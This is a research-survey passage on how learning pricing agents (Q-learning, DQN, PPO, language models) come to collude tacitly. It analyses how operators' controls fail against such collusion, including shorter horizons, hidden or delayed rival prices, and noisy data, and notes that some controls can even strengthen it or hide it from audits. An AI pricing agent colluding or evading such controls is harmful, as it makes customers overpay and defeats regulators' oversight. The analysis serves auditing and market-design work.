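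Longer games leave more room for cooperation before the end. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students play up to 30 games of known length, with a new partner each time. The treatment most favourable to cooperation had eight rounds and a modest gain from defecting. In the later games of that treatment, 88.2% of students cooperated in the first round and 3.0% in the last round. With four rounds and a larger gain from defecting, 19.5% cooperated in the first round.

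With experience, most students came to use threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round as long as the partner does, then defects. In the favourable treatment, the share of play fitting this pattern rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. If a partner plans to defect in round 7, the best reply is to defect in round 6, so thresholds should move earlier. They moved by only about one round for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated many more games. In these simulations, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four treatments, but in the favourable one it could remain above 80% after 1,000 games.

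To predict who would cooperate at the start, they adapted the basin of attraction to a known end. In a game of H rounds, a player must be at least this confident that its partner will follow grim trigger:

ℓ / [(H − 1) + ℓ − g].

One four-round game and one eight-round game had payoffs chosen so that both required a confidence of 0.41. In the first 15 games, 49% of students cooperated in the opening round of each. Longer games therefore seem to encourage early cooperation because there is more to gain from cooperating, not because people get lost in a longer chain of reasoning.

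This formula gives the same answer as the one for endless play if H equals the effective horizon. In the two-price market, the required confidence is therefore about 5% both for 20 known rounds and for endless play at a δ of 0.95. So for players who do not reason backwards, a known end after 20 rounds discourages an attempt at collusion no more than discounting with the same effective horizon does. If the agents reprice hourly and the deadline is a week away, the required confidence falls to about 0.5%.

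### Learning agents with a deadline

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, tested whether learning agents would discover backward induction. Two sellers have 20 rounds to sell a limited stock, like airlines selling seats on a flight. Demand uses the standard market's formula and parameters, scaled up to 1,000 customers per round. Each seller starts with 8,800 units, or 440 per round. That is too few to meet the demand it would face at the standard competitive price of 1.47, so the competitive price rises to 1.69, while the monopoly price stays at 1.92. Each agent aims to maximise its total profit over the 20 rounds.

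Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of agents with each of two common methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network that estimates the value of each price. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts a network's probabilities of choosing each price. The DQN pairs trained for 50,000 episodes and the PPO pairs for 1,000. Both kinds of pair first learned to compete, and then their prices gradually rose together. Late in training, PPO pairs reached 0.43 and DQN pairs 0.23 on a collusion index that runs from 0 at the competitive level to 1 at the monopoly level. The index averages the two sellers' profit gains and is lower when those gains are unequal.

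The DQN agents raised their prices during an episode and then undercut each other near the end. They had learned that nobody can punish a late price cut, but had not carried that reasoning back to the beginning. The PPO agents started with high prices, undercut each other slowly, and were still colluding when the episode ended. Both kinds of agent colluded more in longer episodes. This also fits incomplete backward induction, because complete backward induction would rule out collusion however long the episode was.

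It is less clear how much enforcement supported these prices. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price, its rival responded only slightly and both soon returned to their previous path. The agent that cut its price broke even over the episode, and its rival lost 0.2%. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as a scheme of reward and punishment, but it is at best weak enforcement, because it removed the gain from cutting the price without imposing a loss.

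The stock limit also makes the low index values hard to interpret. In the appendix to the 2024 preprint of *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, DQN agents with unlimited stock colluded more strongly from the first round and reacted more sharply to a forced price cut, though they still undercut each other near the end. The stock limit therefore explains at least part of why agents with limited stock colluded less than the agents in earlier studies of endless markets.

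### Hidden endings and chained tasks

If the operator hides the last round, collusion should in theory become easier, because backward induction has no starting point. An otherwise patient agent's own estimate of the chance of another round then acts as its discount factor, and an estimate of 39% is enough for grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price.

Friedrich and colleagues' agents did not show this effect. When they could no longer see which round they were in, the index fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.36 for PPO and from 0.23 to 0.19 for DQN. One likely reason is that the agents could still see their remaining stock, which roughly indicates the round.

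In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had language models play 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which they could exchange messages. The prompt gave the current round number but not the length of the game. Average cooperation stayed between 0.89 and 0.95 through round 15. With these payoffs, a model needs to see at least a 50% chance of another round for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Pechon-Elkins and Chun first judged the result against the backward-induction prediction, but later corrected this because the models did not know when the game would end. The experiment had no comparison group that knew the length, so we cannot tell from it how much the hidden ending contributed to cooperation.

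Agents can also work out a game's hidden length from experience. In *The Shadow of the Past*, Leopold-Wildburger studied teams of people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing its length, then played again with new partners. The teams apparently used earlier games to estimate when the next one would end, and treated it as finite.

The opposite problem arises when an operator divides work into short tasks with known ends but gives the same agents one task after another. The last round of a task is then not the last round of the relationship. Suppose that each task has k rounds and that, after each one, there is a probability q that the same two sellers meet again and remember what happened. A seller that undercuts in the last round of a task gains 0.074 and loses 0.115 in each later round. It expects kq/(1 − q) such rounds, so grim trigger can hold the monopoly price throughout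 if

q/(1 − q) ≥ 0.65/k.

For tasks of one round, q must be at least 39%, the same as the critical discount factor. The minimum falls to 11% for tasks of five rounds and 3% for tasks of 20 rounds. A known end therefore works as a control only if the agents are very unlikely to meet again or carry nothing over from one task to the next. Dal Bó met this condition by never pairing the same two students twice and by arranging the matches so that a student's choices could not influence anyone they would meet later.

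## How observing rivals sustains collusion

The thresholds so far assume that a seller learns of its rival's price cut before it next sets a price. An operator could prevent this by hiding rivals' prices or reporting them late or imprecisely, instead of changing how patient the agents are or how long the market lasts.

### Missed and late detection

Suppose that a seller in the standard market notices a rival's price cut with probability ρ and never suspects a cut that did not happen. Let G be the one-period gain from undercutting the monopoly price (D − C, or 0.074) and L the profit lost in each period after collusion ends (C − N, or 0.115). A seller that undercuts once gains G immediately. With probability ρ its rival notices and charges the competitive price from then on, which costs the first seller L in every later period. Those losses are worth δL/(1 − δ) today, so undercutting does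 not pay if

G ≤ ρδL/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ G/(G + ρL).

Keppo and colleagues prove the same condition for a market with linear demand. In the standard market, the critical discount factor is 0.39 when detection is certain, 0.56 when the detection probability ρ is 0.5 and 0.87 when ρ is 0.1. For agents with a discount factor δ of 0.95, collusion at the monopoly price remains worthwhile unless ρ falls below about 3.4% per period, so they would still collude if their data feed missed nine price cuts in ten.

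Late reports have the same effect as slow repricing. If the rival can respond only d periods after the first cut, the critical discount factor becomes 0.39^(1/d), which is 0.63 for a lag of two periods and 0.91 for ten. At a δ of 0.95, the lag must reach 19 periods to rule out the monopoly price, and lower prices survive longer lags:

| Price both sellers hold (δ = 0.95) | Lowest detection probability that sustains it | Shortest lag that prevents it |
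|---|---|---|
| 1.92 | 3.4% | 19 periods |
| 1.80 | 1.9% | 27 periods |
| 1.70 | 1.1% | 35 periods |
| 1.60 | 0.6% | 46 periods |

A fixed detection lag deters collusion more than random detection with the same average wait. When ρ is 3.4%, a seller that keeps undercutting goes unnoticed for 29 periods on average, but the effect is about the same as that of a fixed lag of 19 periods. This is because random detection sometimes catches the seller early, and losses that begin early weigh heavily.

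Neither control does much to stop a firm from colluding if it discounts future profits only because of interest. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a lag in observing rivals' prices would have to last about 19 years to make undercutting the monopoly price worthwhile. A lag of hours or days matters only if the agents discount heavily over that time.

In Keppo and colleagues' model, how patient each seller must be to sustain collusion depends on how well its rival can detect cheating. If seller 2 cannot detect anything, seller 1 will undercut it however patient seller 1 is. In theory, preventing one of the two agents from observing its rival is therefore enough to stop collusion, but this puts that agent's owner at a disadvantage because the rival can undercut the agent without being punished. When the researchers hid the rival's price history from one of two language-model agents, prices fell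 from 22% to 7% above the competitive level.

Hiding prices does not by itself reduce ρ to zero, because a seller in the standard market can still infer a price cut from its own sales. But if demand fluctuates at random, poor sales might result from either a rival's price cut or weak demand. The seller can then miss a real price cut or infer one that did not happen, and the formula above allows only for the first mistake.

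### Price wars without cheating

Suppose both sellers watch a public sales figure that looks suspicious in 50% of periods when someone has cheated and in 5% of periods when nobody has. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends collusion for good, which happens after 20 periods on average. At a δ of 0.95, the sellers' profit gain, averaged with discounting, is only 0.51. If they instead compete for two periods after each alarm and then return to the monopoly price, the gain rises to 0.92. Two periods of competition are still enough to deter cheating, but one would not be.

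Patience cannot make up for a signal that is too unreliable. Let φ be the probability of a false alarm and P the total cost to a seller of each punishment. Cheating raises the probability of punishment from φ to ρ, so deterrence requires (ρ − φ)P to be at least G. But honest sellers also suffer the punishment with probability φ, which costs them φP per period on average. The lowest cost that still deters cheating is therefore

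φG/(ρ − φ).

Collusion is worth having only if this is less than L. In the standard market, the monopoly price is worth defending only if cheating makes an alarm at least 65% more likely. For example, if an alarm sounds in 25% of honest periods, it must sound in more than 41% of periods with cheating. Below that threshold, punishments cost more than collusion earns at any δ below 1. Harsher punishments do not help, because a larger P raises the cost of every false alarm.

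*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) introduced the model that most work on this problem starts from. Firms sell an identical product and choose how much to produce. The market price depends on their total output and on a random shock to demand, and no firm sees what the others produced. The firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, produce the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the two effects balance.

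Every firm knows that nobody cheats in this equilibrium and that each price war begins because demand was weak. The firms still fight the price war, because if they excused low prices, they could overproduce without being punished. A firm also can't gain by cutting its own output while the others compete. Green and Porter also note that under the most profitable schemes, firms give up some profit in normal periods to make price wars rarer or shorter.

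Green and Porter showed that repeated price collapses can be part of how successful collusion works, though observers had often taken them as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing. This matters for anyone auditing a market from its prices. Green and Porter thought that firms would probably need an explicit agreement to coordinate on such an elaborate scheme, but accepted that a tacit agreement was logically possible.

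### When faster information hurts collusion

When players can observe each other's actions perfectly, faster responses always make collusion easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that have the same effect under perfect monitoring: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between actions, and shorter delays before players receive accumulated information. When information is noisy, shortening the periods or the delays can make cooperation harder.

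The standard market shows why delayed reports can help colluders. Suppose the public figure looks suspicious in 50% of periods with cheating and 25% without. If the sellers must react to each figure separately, false alarms cost them at least 0.074 per period, and the profit gain cannot exceed about 0.35 however patient they are. Now suppose the figures arrive in pairs, and the sellers start a price war only if both look suspicious. This happens 6.25% of the time if nobody cheats and 12.5% if someone cheats in one of the two periods. The punishment must be harsher because it is rarer, but its expected cost to sellers who don't cheat is 0.074 per pair of periods instead of per period. The highest profit gain for very patient sellers therefore rises to about 0.68.

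This works only if the sellers choose their second price before they can see the first figure. A seller that knew the first figure looked normal could undercut in the second period without risk. An operator who replaces a live but noisy feed with a periodic summary might therefore strengthen collusion, even though a delay weakens it when the data are exact.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, take the argument to its limit. They prove that two firms choosing quantities cannot earn more than competitive profits, as the time between their moves shrinks to zero, if three conditions hold:

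- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it quickly.
- The information depends only on their total output, so it cannot show which firm overproduced.

Shorter periods help collusion by reducing the gain from cheating in any one period, but they also leave less time for noise in the average price to cancel out. If the firms move four times as often, the gain from cheating in each period falls to a quarter, but the false-alarm probability required to deter cheating falls only to about half. False alarms per year therefore roughly double, and as periods get even shorter, the losses from false alarms eventually wipe out all the gains from collusion. Letting the firms compensate each other does not solve this, because a payment that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other to do so.

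In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, the interest rate is 10% a year and the random variation in the daily average price is about as large as the monopoly price itself. Firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than competitive profits, compared with 12.5% more under perfect collusion, so their profit gain is at most about 0.12 of the gain from perfect collusion. Firms can collude more if they adjust output less often, until each act of cheating lasts long enough to be too profitable.

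Speed and patience therefore have opposite effects on collusion in this model. If the time between moves stays fixed and the interest rate falls towards zero, the firms can come arbitrarily close to perfect collusion. Shortening AI agents' horizon makes collusion harder, but slowing the agents down could make it easier.

The type of information matters as much as its speed. Sannikov and Skrzypacz contrast their result with Pearce and colleagues' model, in which news arrives as separate events. If cheating makes an event more likely, players can punish when it occurs, and some cooperation survives no matter how often they move. If cooperation makes the event more likely, they have to punish its absence. In a very short period the event is almost always absent even when everyone cooperates, so cooperation collapses.

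The cartel of companies producing lysine, an amino acid, faced the third of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's conditions. Its members first agreed on a target price, but when prices fell they could only blame one another, because they couldn't tell who had cheated. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly totals showed which company had cheated, and they replaced a continuous stream of price information.

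People in laboratory experiments show at least part of this pattern. In Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo's *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, players repeatedly chose quantities and saw only a noisy price, and the time they had to wait before changing output varied. Being able to respond faster did not help them collude, although it would with perfect monitoring.

### Q-learning agents that see only a noisy price

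Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, the team behind the standard market, also tested whether learning agents could collude in Green and Porter's setting (*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, 2021). Two Q-learning agents each choose one of 15 outputs between 70 and 105. The price is a demand level minus their total output, and the demand level is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Production costs nothing. Each agent earns an average of 10,000 per period when both produce the competitive output of 100, and 11,250 when both produce the monopoly output of 75. The agents have a δ of 0.95 and see only the last period's price. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous, because a low price could come from weak demand or a rival that produced more.

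Calzolari and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. To separate the effect of noisy observation from that of random demand, they also ran versions with constant demand and versions in which the agents saw both past outputs. The average profit gains were:

| What the agents see | Constant demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents' last outputs | 0.842 | 0.797 |
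| Only the last price | 0.896 | 0.763 |

Random demand lowers the profit gain by 0.044 when agents see outputs and by 0.134 when they see only the price. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the difference, about 0.09, to imperfect monitoring. When they widened the range of demand to 250–350, the effect grew to 0.17–0.18, but the profit gain was still 0.72.

When demand was constant, agents that saw only the price colluded more than those that saw both outputs. In that case an agent can get all the information it needs from the price, and seeing only the price shrinks its Q-table from 3,375 entries to 555. Calzolari and colleagues suggest that the agents explore a smaller table more thoroughly, or that simpler strategies are easier to coordinate.

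The agents could not have copied Green and Porter's price wars exactly, because they remember only one period and cannot count how long a war has lasted. If they responded to a low price by competing, the price would stay below the trigger level for ever. They learned a gradual version instead. After a low price, an agent raises its output, but by little enough that the next price is somewhat higher. It responds to that price with a smaller increase. Because the punishment becomes less severe as the price recovers, the market returns to collusion without the agents having to count periods.

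When the researchers forced one agent to overproduce, the other raised its output too. This is better evidence of enforcement than a matched price cut, because the agent loses profit in the short term by retaliating. Its best immediate reply to a rival that produces ten more units is to produce five fewer. The agents also started price wars after demand fell, as firms do in Green and Porter's model, but without agreement or communication.

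Collusion survived most of the changes that Calzolari and colleagues tried. The profit gain was 0.73 with three agents and 0.67 with four, and it rose to 0.87 when demand shocks tended to persist from one period to the next. New partners disrupted collusion more. When the researchers paired trained agents with agents they had not trained with and turned off random exploration, the profit gain fell from 0.75 to about 0.40. It recovered to above 0.60 within a few thousand periods, compared with the hundreds of thousands that the original training had taken.

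These results suggest that blurring data is a weak control on collusion among Q-learning agents, at least at these noise levels and with a δ of 0.95. They do not contradict Sannikov and Skrzypacz, whose result concerns the limit of very frequent moves, where agents get worse information per move as moves speed up. Calzolari and colleagues instead kept the noise per period fixed. They also point out that sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon can watch each rival's price in real time, so in many online markets the data would not be blurred.

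### What theory predicts for learning agents

Simulations show that agents can learn to collude from noisy data, but each simulation covers only one market and one set of parameters. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of the folk theorem for learning agents with limited memory. The result applies to Q-learning and to a family of methods that shift an agent's strategy towards whatever seems to earn more. If agents observe all of their rivals' actions (perfect monitoring), are patient enough and have a long enough memory, then almost any combination of payoffs above the players' minimax levels can be closely matched by an equilibrium in which any player who deviates earns strictly less. Agents that start close enough to that equilibrium and learn in small enough steps will very probably stay there.

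Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that collusion can persist once reinforcement learning agents are near it, and that the same is true of competition. This is weaker than their conclusion that collusion is an inherent feature of reinforcement learning with several agents, because the theorem does not establish how often agents that start with no knowledge of the market will reach either outcome.

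Under imperfect monitoring, the result depends on whether the agents see the same signal. If they all see the same noisy price, the theorem still holds for equilibria in which players respond only to a limited number of recent signals and any deviation leaves the deviator strictly worse off. If each agent sees a private signal, such as its own sales, it does not know what its rival has seen. The usual equilibrium concept then requires each player to keep updating its beliefs about the other's observations, the other's beliefs, and so on. Agents with a short memory generally cannot do this, so the theorem does not cover many of the equilibria available to ideal players. Collusion is still possible with private signals, because agents can settle on any strategies that are strictly the best replies available within their memory, including some that ideal players would abandon.

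In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study which equilibrium the agents reach. Their agents form beliefs about their rivals' strategies, test these against noisy observations and replace beliefs that fail. An agent occasionally also replaces a belief that has passed, but less often the more it expects to earn. The worst-off agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, so the arrangements that last longest are those that give the worst-off agent the most.

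Observing rivals favours collusion when firms choose quantities. Wang and Wu prove that, with enough patience, memory and monitoring accuracy, and suitable learning settings, every outcome that persists in the long run gives each firm more than its competitive profit. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level. The result depends on the learning rule they study, and it describes behaviour as exploration becomes vanishingly rare, which could take a very long time.

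Wang and Wu also prove that a longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's profit in the selected outcome, as measured by the firms' own beliefs. For Calzolari and colleagues' agents, however, the profit gain was about the same with a memory of two periods as with one, but fell to 0.65 with three. This is probably because a longer memory enlarges the Q-table and leaves less experience for each entry, a problem that disappears in the long run that Wang and Wu study. For Q-learning agents with limited training, shortening the memory from three periods to one could therefore increase collusion.

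## What the discount factor does to Q-learning agents

In theory, two sellers in the standard market can hold the monopoly price at any δ above 0.39 and a lower collusive price at almost any δ. But when researchers lower δ in the learning rule, Q-learning agents mostly stop colluding while δ is still well above the theoretical minimum for collusion.

### Enforcement at a δ of 0.95

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured profits after the agents' strategies had settled. In their main setting, with a δ of 0.95, the average profit gain was 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates.

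To test whether agents punished price cuts, they forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that maximised its profit in that period. The cut was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases, and the agent lost 3–4% of its discounted profits on average. When both agents had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods.

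The response to small price cuts is the best evidence of enforcement. If one seller lowers its price from 1.78 to 1.74, a rival interested only in current profit would charge 1.59. The rival instead learns to charge 1.54, giving up some current profit to punish the cut. Across the learning settings, harsher punishments were correlated with higher profit gains (a correlation of 0.76).

### Lowering δ in the standard market

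When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ, the profit gain fell smoothly, to 0.16 at a δ of 0.35. Much of that 0.16 could be due to the price grid, because none of the agents' 15 prices was exactly the competitive price. If both sellers charge the next price above it, about 1.51, their profit gain is about 0.12. The agents were therefore close to competing at a δ of 0.35, although grim trigger could have sustained a price of about 1.88 and a profit gain of 0.99.

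The profit gain had started to fall well before δ reached the critical value of 0.39. A simplified version of the market in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) suggests why. The agents could choose only the competitive price or the monopoly price. The collusive strategy they learned most often was win-stay-lose-shift, in which an agent charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged the same price last period and the competitive price otherwise. Once the agents have stopped exploring, this strategy is an equilibrium at any δ above 0.27.

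Collusion requires a higher discount factor (δ) while the agents are still exploring, because a rival's random price cuts interrupt it whatever the agent does. Den Boer and colleagues derive a formula for the minimum δ, which is 0.39 if the agents pick prices at random in 10% of periods, 0.61 at 20%, and 0.95 at 29%. Exploration fades over time, so agents with a lower δ have to wait longer before collusion is worth learning, and by then they seldom try it by chance. The probability that both agents randomly pick the high price in the same period falls from 2.1% when they explore in 29% of periods to 0.25% when they explore in 10%.

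### Why the curve bends

Below a δ of 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, which a pure loss of patience cannot explain. Calvano and colleagues think the cause is a second effect of δ in the update rule. Suppose an agent has earned a profit of π per period for so long that its table entry has settled at π/(1 − δ). The rule gives the latest profit a weight of α, so the latest profit makes up this share of the new entry:

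απ ÷ [π/(1 − δ)] = α(1 − δ).

With a learning rate α of 0.15, the share is 0.75% at a δ of 0.95, 9.75% at 0.35 and 15% at 0. Lowering δ therefore makes an agent both less patient and quicker to overwrite what it has learned. While its rival is exploring widely, much of the new information is noise, and an agent that reacts strongly to it may learn worse. If so, the small rise in profit at low δ would be seeming collusion.

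The profit gain also declines as δ gets very close to 1, because learning becomes too slow. If an agent keeps repeating one price in the same situation, each update closes only a share α(1 − δ) of the gap between the entry and its true value. Halving the gap takes about 7 updates at δ = 0.35, 92 at 0.95 and 4,600 at 0.999. Den Boer and colleagues suggest that exploration fades before the entries reach their true values. In their two-price market, the share of sessions that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell to zero as δ approached 1, even when they made exploration fade ten times more slowly.

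An operator who changes δ in a Q-learning agent therefore changes two things at once. To separate them, a researcher could hold α(1 − δ) constant, which would mean reducing α from 0.15 to about 0.012 when lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35. This test would be imperfect, because a lower α also slows learning about prices the agent rarely tries.

### Comparing the agents with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learning agents with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player earns 50 by defecting against a cooperator, who earns 12, and both earn 25 if both defect. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. They combined each reward with four values of δ and trained 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination. The human results came partly from earlier experiments and partly from 240 new participants. The table shows how often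 the agents cooperated, followed by how often people did:

| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% / 8% | 0% / 21% | 3% / 45% |
| 0.75 | 0% / 19% | 0.35% / 60% | 31% / 68% |
| 0.90 | 9% / 36% | 39% / 80% | 66% / 89% |
| 0.95 | 38% / 52% | 55% / 83% | 60% / 88% |

The critical discount factors for grim trigger in these games are 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, from the lowest reward to the highest. Cooperation becomes risk dominant at 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39. The agents needed discount factors far above both thresholds to cooperate. With a reward of 40 and a δ of 0.75, a player need only be 27% sure that its partner will follow grim trigger for cooperation to be worth trying. People cooperated about 60% of the time in this game, but the agents almost never did.

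The two sets of figures are not fully comparable. For people, δ was the chance of another round, while for the agents it was a parameter in the learning rule. People also changed partners between games, and their averages include their first attempts, whereas the agents' figures cover only play after training. Kasberger and colleagues suggest that people do better in difficult games because they start with a lifetime of experience cooperating and can infer what a partner intends.

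With a reward of 48, the agents cooperated less at a δ of 0.95 than at 0.90. Kasberger and colleagues attribute this to a strategy they call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two agents that follow it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy probably arises when both agents become dissatisfied with mutual defection at about the same time, try cooperating, and earn the reward. It involves no enforcement, because an agent that defected in a cooperative round would earn 50 instead of 48 and lose nothing afterwards. Some of the cooperation in the table is therefore equivalent to seeming collusion, and the drop at 0.95 does not show that greater patience makes enforcement harder. People also cooperated slightly less at the higher δ, although they did not use this strategy.

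Lowering δ reduces cooperation more when agents explore more. In the main experiment, an agent tried each entry in its table about 20 times purely at random. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 1,000, cooperation rose to 85% with a reward of 40 and a δ of 0.95, and to 91% with a reward of 48. These rates are slightly higher than people's. But cooperation fell in the less favourable games, and at a δ of 0.5 it disappeared at every reward. With a reward of 40, lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 reduced cooperation by 65 percentage points among agents that explored extensively, compared with 16 points in the main experiment.

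Stable partnerships also affect cooperation. When Kasberger and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled partners within groups of ten agents, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and the reward was at least 40.

### Prices that fall in booms

If demand varies, a change in δ can alter when customers overpay as well as how much. Sellers are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high, so those with limited patience may have to lower their prices then. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to do this. Two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and they see whether demand is high or low before setting their prices. The monopoly price is 3 when demand is low and 5 when it is high. The agents choose from 11 prices between 0 and 5.

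Ye ran 1,000 sessions at each δ from 0.60 to 0.99. In theory, a δ of 0.60 is just enough for grim trigger to hold both monopoly prices, and sellers have to charge less in booms than in slumps only if δ is below 0.58. The agents behaved as if they were less patient:

- At the lowest values of δ, they mostly charged about 0.5 whatever the demand, which is the lowest price above cost.
- Between about 0.70 and 0.85, they most often charged less in booms than in slumps. Their boom prices were close to competitive.
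- At the highest values, they most often charged one fairly high price regardless of demand, although theory predicts higher prices in booms.

At a δ of 0.96, sellers in the sessions with a single price charged 2.66 on average and earned about 81% of monopoly profit. When Ye forced one seller to undercut by 0.5, the cut was profitable in 17% of cases if demand was low and 31% if it was high. Punishment therefore usually made undercutting unprofitable, but less reliably when demand was high.

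An operator who lowers δ only partly could end up with agents that compete when demand is high and collude when it is low. An audit during a boom would then miss the collusion. The pattern also depends on what each agent can observe. If only one agent observes demand, the other punishes its low prices during booms as if they were cheating, and prices end up low throughout.

### Does such slow learning matter?

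Den Boer and colleagues doubt that such collusion threatens real markets. Calvano and colleagues' agents took between 400,000 and several million periods to settle. At a δ of 0.95, all profits after period 165 contribute less than 0.1% of a firm's discounted total, so a firm with that δ would have no reason to care about collusion that comes so late. Raising δ to 0.999975 would move that cutoff from period 165 to about period 400,000, but Q-learning works badly at such values.

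In the first 165 periods, the agents choose almost every price at random, yet they earn 0.280 per period on average, compared with a competitive profit of 0.223. Den Boer and colleagues show that this gain comes entirely from the set of permitted prices, most of which are above the competitive price. If the permitted prices were spread evenly around the competitive one, random pricing would earn only 0.172.

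The timing objection assumes that the firm discounts the future at the same rate as its program, but the two rates can differ. Suppose a firm discounts at 5% a year. If its program reprices every minute, it reaches period 400,000 after about nine months, when a profit is worth 96% of the same profit at the start. If the program reprices hourly, it takes 46 years to reach that period, and the profit is worth only 11%. The objection is therefore strong for markets with hourly or daily repricing, but the program's δ alone does not determine how strong it is.

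Calvano and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They point out that profits start to rise long before the agents' strategies settle, and that firms could train their agents in simulations before using them. To test how well such training would carry over, they paired trained agents with new partners. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, which suggests that agents learn to coordinate with a particular partner. The gain then recovered most of the way, and the agents settled again in less than a tenth of the original time.

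A separate criticism of the forced price cuts is that strategies can pass this test without forming an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues construct two such strategies. If seller 1 cuts its price, both sellers charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one, so the cut is unprofitable at any δ above 0.27. But seller 1 does not respond when seller 2 cuts its price, and a test that forces only seller 1 to cut would miss this. In their simulations of the two-price market, 41% of sessions ended with both agents following win-stay-lose-shift, 2% ended with both following grim trigger, and 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing did not come from collusive equilibria.

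Calvano and colleagues partly answer this by also checking whether each agent's strategy was the best reply to its rival's. Both agents' strategies were best replies in about half of the sessions, and the average profit gain in those sessions was also 0.85. At such high prices, a seller can raise its current profit by undercutting. If undercutting still doesn't raise its overall profit, the rival's later response must cancel the gain, so punishment must be supporting the prices in those sessions. The evidence is weaker for the other half, although the agents were usually close to a best reply.

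A later version of *Artificial Collusion* shifts the emphasis to how much the simulated firms have in common. They use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though a simple alternative pricing rule would earn more. The paper argues that this degree of coordination points to an explicit cartel agreement. This is a fair objection to the claim that firms would reach collusion independently, but sellers who buy the same pricing software from one supplier could meet several of these conditions without agreeing on anything.

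### Learners without a discount factor

The most direct reply to the objection about speed is a faster algorithm. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, uses soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices. Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, whereas a neural network also updates its estimates for similar prices. Soft actor-critic can also explore more in situations where it is less certain which price to choose. In the standard market, these agents reached collusive outcomes in some runs within 50,000 periods, about six years of hourly repricing.

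These agents have no δ for an operator to lower. Frick avoids discounting because any convenient value is implausible when periods are short. A δ of 0.99 per half-hour, for example, makes a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of the same profit today. The agents maximise their long-run average profit per period instead. In Frick's method, leaving aside a term that encourages exploration, the bracket in the Q-learning update rule becomes

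π − average profit + value of the next situation.

Subtracting the average keeps the values from growing without limit, as δ does in Q-learning. A one-off gain from undercutting adds nothing to a long-run average, so these agents resemble agents with a δ extremely close to 1. An operator would have to replace their objective to make them short-sighted.

Without discounting, the agents did not collude more than Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents. Over 100 runs, their profit gain averaged about 0.30 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Two sellers picking prices at random from the permitted range would earn more than that average. When Frick forced price cuts after 50,000 periods, 36% were unprofitable. After 10,000 periods the share was 41%, but prices were then near the competitive level, where a cut gains little even without punishment. In the runs with unprofitable cuts, the rival lowered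 its price after the cut, and both agents then gradually raised their prices again. When cuts were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, so an agent had little incentive to learn to undercut.

Faster learning does not always produce enforcement. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, and those agents reached profit gains above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods but charged high prices whatever their rivals did. Learners that also estimate what their unused prices would have earned are faster too, but Frick notes that they typically end up at competitive prices.

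## High prices among agents that cannot plan ahead or see their rivals

Some Q-learning agents keep prices high even when they ignore future profits and cannot respond to what their rivals did, so shortening their planning horizon or limiting what they observe may not lower their prices.

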